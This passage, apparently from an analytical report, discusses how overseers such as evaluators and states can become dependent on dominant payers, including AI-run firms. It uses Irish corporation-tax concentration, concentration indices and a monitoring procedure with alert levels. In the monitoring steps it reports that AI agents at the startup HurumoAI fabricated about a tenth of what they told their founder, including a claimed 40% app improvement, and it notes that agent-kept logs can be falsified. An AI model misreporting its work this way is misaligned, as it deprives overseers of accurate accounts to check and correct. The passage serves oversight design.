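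Past purchasing decisions are better evidence than ownership or software. An analyst can check whether two firms changed overseers in the same month or after the same finding. But clients rarely leave, so a few years of records may contain only one or two departures. Changes in monthly spending provide more data, although two firms may also cut spending together because demand for their products fell. Comparing AI-run firms with human-run ones in the same industry would help show whether falling demand explains the cuts.

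AI-run firms may allow a test that would be difficult with human managers. With the owners' permission, a researcher could give copies of two purchasing systems the same 100 invented reports and record which ones lead each system to drop the overseer. Suppose each system drops it in 50 cases. Both would drop it in about 25 cases if their decisions were independent, and in 50 if they always agreed. If both drop it in 40 cases, that is 15 more than independence predicts, out of a possible 25 more, so the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. The systems might behave differently if they recognized the test, and the result would be out of date after the next software update.

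When no good estimate of similarity exists, the overseer should publish the index at similarities of 0 and 1. For the ten firms, the index then ranges from 0.025 to 0.25. A range this wide shows that the overseer knows too little about the firms, but it doesn't prove that they coordinate.

### When the payer supports a state

A state oversees every company in its territory, and it needs tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which get much of their money from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, more tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, and the state would have less financial reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

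Ireland is the closest published precedent, although the companies that pay its taxes are not run by AI. Corporation tax, a tax on company profits, made up almost a third of Ireland's tax revenue in 2025, excluding one-off payments that followed a European court ruling. Revenue, the Irish tax authority, reports that ten companies paid €18.6 billion, or 56%, of the €32.9 billion in corporation tax. When it counted each corporate group as one payer, the top ten groups paid €19.5 billion, or 59%.

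The largest payers are more dominant than those totals suggest. Brian Cronin, an economist at Ireland's budget watchdog, estimates that three groups paid about 46% of corporation tax in 2024, and two of them, both technology groups, paid almost 40% (Cronin, 2026, *More concentration, more risk*). *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (Irish Times, 2026) names the three.

These are estimates, because the state doesn't publish what each company pays, and Cronin calls them "much cruder than we would like". They still set rough limits on the HHI for corporation tax. If two groups together paid 40% of the tax, a third paid 6% and the next seven together paid 14%, the index was between about 0.09 and 0.13.

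Publishing only the top ten's share can hide a growing dependence on the top three. The ten largest groups paid about 56% of corporation tax in 2021, and their share has risen by only about three percentage points since. But the top three's share rose from an average of about a third between 2017 and 2021, by Cronin's earlier estimates, to 46% in 2024.

It also matters whether a monitor follows the same payers over time. The groups in the 2025 top ten increased their share of corporation tax by 11 points from 48% in 2021, while the share paid by the 2021 top ten fell from about 56% to 48%. Tracking only today's largest payers backward will nearly always make growth look dramatic, because it leaves out payers that were once among the largest but have since shrunk. A monitor should report the shares of both sets of payers.

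The two technology groups' share is smaller when measured against all tax revenue. Corporation tax provides about three in every ten euros that the Irish government collects, according to RTÉ, so the two groups would supply roughly 12% of all tax revenue, or 6% each if they paid equal amounts. These figures show how much Ireland could lose, but they aren't evidence that it treats the companies leniently. Cronin warns that changes in American tax or trade policy could alter where the companies locate, and he argues that Ireland should save more than the 13% of corporation tax it plans to set aside. Savings would help the state cope with losing a large taxpayer, as a reserve helps an evaluator cope with losing a large client.

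AI-run companies could make a state more dependent on a few taxpayers even if corporation tax became no more concentrated. Suppose a state collects €100 billion, with €70 billion coming from people's wages and spending and €30 billion from company profits. One company pays €6 billion, a fifth of the profit tax. If automation shifts €35 billion in tax from people to companies, and that company still pays a fifth of the profit tax, it will pay €13 billion, and its share of all tax revenue will rise from 6% to 13%. The state should therefore track both how much of its revenue comes from profit tax and how much of that tax each company pays.

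A state that depends on a few payers has more options than an evaluator in the same position. It can tax other things, borrow, or pass a law that makes leaving more expensive, and a company usually can't escape its taxes without moving profits or operations elsewhere. But when the overseer is a legislature, a dominant payer can seek a law that is weaker for everyone, rather than just a softer report on itself.

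### A monitoring procedure

No existing system tracks all of this. A body that neither the overseer nor its payers can dismiss, such as a public audit office, needs to run the procedure below.

1. **Collect the ledger.** The overseer submits its payments, in-kind support and signed contracts by payer group every quarter. It switches to monthly reports when a payer reaches one of the alert levels below. Outsiders without access to the ledger can use tax filings, public contracts and voluntary disclosures.
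2. **Identify who decides.** For each large payer, the monitor records its controlling owner, whether an AI system chooses the overseer and which model the system uses. Delaware's draft would help a little, because its AI companies would have to tell business partners that they are autonomous. It wouldn't cover an ordinary company that uses AI agents to buy services.
3. **Check the records.** The monitor compares the ledger with bank statements. It shouldn't rely only on reports from a payer's AI agents. At HurumoAI, a startup staffed mostly by AI agents, the founder estimated that they made up 10% of what they told him (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). One reported that an app's performance had improved by 40% when nobody had done any work on it. Delaware's draft requires each company's AI agent to keep a log of its activities, according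 to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, but a log has the same weakness if the agent can write whatever it likes.
4. **Calculate the measures.** The monitor works out the largest-payer share for the past year, for current payments and for signed contracts. It adds the index for coordinated payers and the time that the overseer's reserves would last without its largest payer.
5. **Set limits for missing data.** Suppose the largest known payer supplies 12% of revenue and the monitor can't trace another 20%. The largest-payer share is then somewhere between 12% and 32%. The upper figure is a reason to demand the missing names, not evidence of dependence.
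6. **Compare the overseer's conduct.** When a payer reaches the review level, the monitor checks whether the overseer treats it differently from smaller payers.

The alert levels can use the same 10%, 15% and 25% thresholds as the rule proposed for AI auditors, with an extra trigger for growth.

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | A payer group supplies over 10%, or supplies over 1% and will pass 15% within a year at its current growth | The overseer names the payer publicly and reports monthly |
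| Review | A payer group supplies over 15% | The monitor checks the overseer's conduct toward the payer |
| Reduce | A payer group supplies over 25% | The overseer finds other income or passes some of the payer's work to another overseer |

The growth trigger would immediately flag the payer at 3% with tenfold growth. A payer whose fees double each year would trigger it at about 8%. The 1% minimum prevents alarms over tiny payers, whose fees can easily grow tenfold from one small contract to the next. For these levels, the monitor could treat payers with a similarity of 0.5 or more as one group. This cutoff, like the three percentages, is a convention.

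### Checking the overseer's conduct

Findings per inspection are the simplest measure of conduct. Suppose an evaluator reports an average of four serious problems per inspection at small payers, but only one when it inspects its largest payer. If the number of problems varies randomly around that average, an equally strict inspection would report one or none about 9% of the time, so a single low result is weak evidence of leniency. If two inspections of the largest payer report only two problems in total, the chance of a result that low falls to about 1.4%.

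Even a clear difference may have an innocent cause, because the largest payer may run safer systems. Random re-audits like those in Gujarat can test that explanation if a second team counts the serious problems the first team missed. If the first team missed 10% of problems at small payers and 40% at the largest, safer systems can't explain the gap. The second team might still have found more at the largest payer because it had more time, so both inspections need similar budgets.

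The monitor should also record how long each report takes to publish. An evaluator might report everything it finds but take 90 days to publish a harsh report on its largest payer, compared with 30 days for other clients. The payer may then release the product before the report appears. The monitor should also compare drafts with final reports and, with Washington Mutual in mind, check whether anyone made the payer fix the problems.

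AI-run payers may make these checks harder. A company without employees has nobody who can warn an evaluator that the company's managers are hiding something. The monitor would depend more on technical records and might need to test the company's systems itself.

### Why the alarm needs a second check

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 overseers are captured, and an alarm based on payer concentration flags 70% of them and 20% of the other 900. It therefore flags 70 captured overseers and 180 others. Only 28% of the flagged overseers are captured, so publicly accusing all of them would be wrong in most cases.

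The alarm is useful if it is used only to choose which overseer to check next. Suppose the conduct check identifies 60% of captured overseers and wrongly fails 10% of overseers that aren't captured.

| | Captured | Not captured | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overseers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Concentration alarm goes off | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Also fail the conduct check | 42 | 18 | 70% |

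An overseer that fails both tests is much more likely to be captured, and the monitor runs only 250 conduct checks instead of 1,000. A 70 percent probability of capture justifies an investigation, but it is still too low to convict anyone.

The improvement is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes. A payer may be large because its systems are complicated, and complicated systems can also cause delays. If these delays raised the failure rate among honest, flagged overseers from 10% to 20%, 36 of them would fail the conduct check and the share of correct results would drop from 70% to 54%. The first alarm could also be much less accurate than the example assumes, since most studies of auditors found no extra leniency toward important clients.

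Requiring both tests also misses more captured overseers, 58 of the 100 instead of the 30 missed by the concentration alarm alone. Some of those 58 may have been captured through friendships or job offers, which wouldn't appear in a ledger. The monitor should therefore run conduct checks on a random sample of overseers that never set off the alarm. In the example, 30 of those 750 overseers (4%) are captured, so a sample of 100 would include about four captured overseers.
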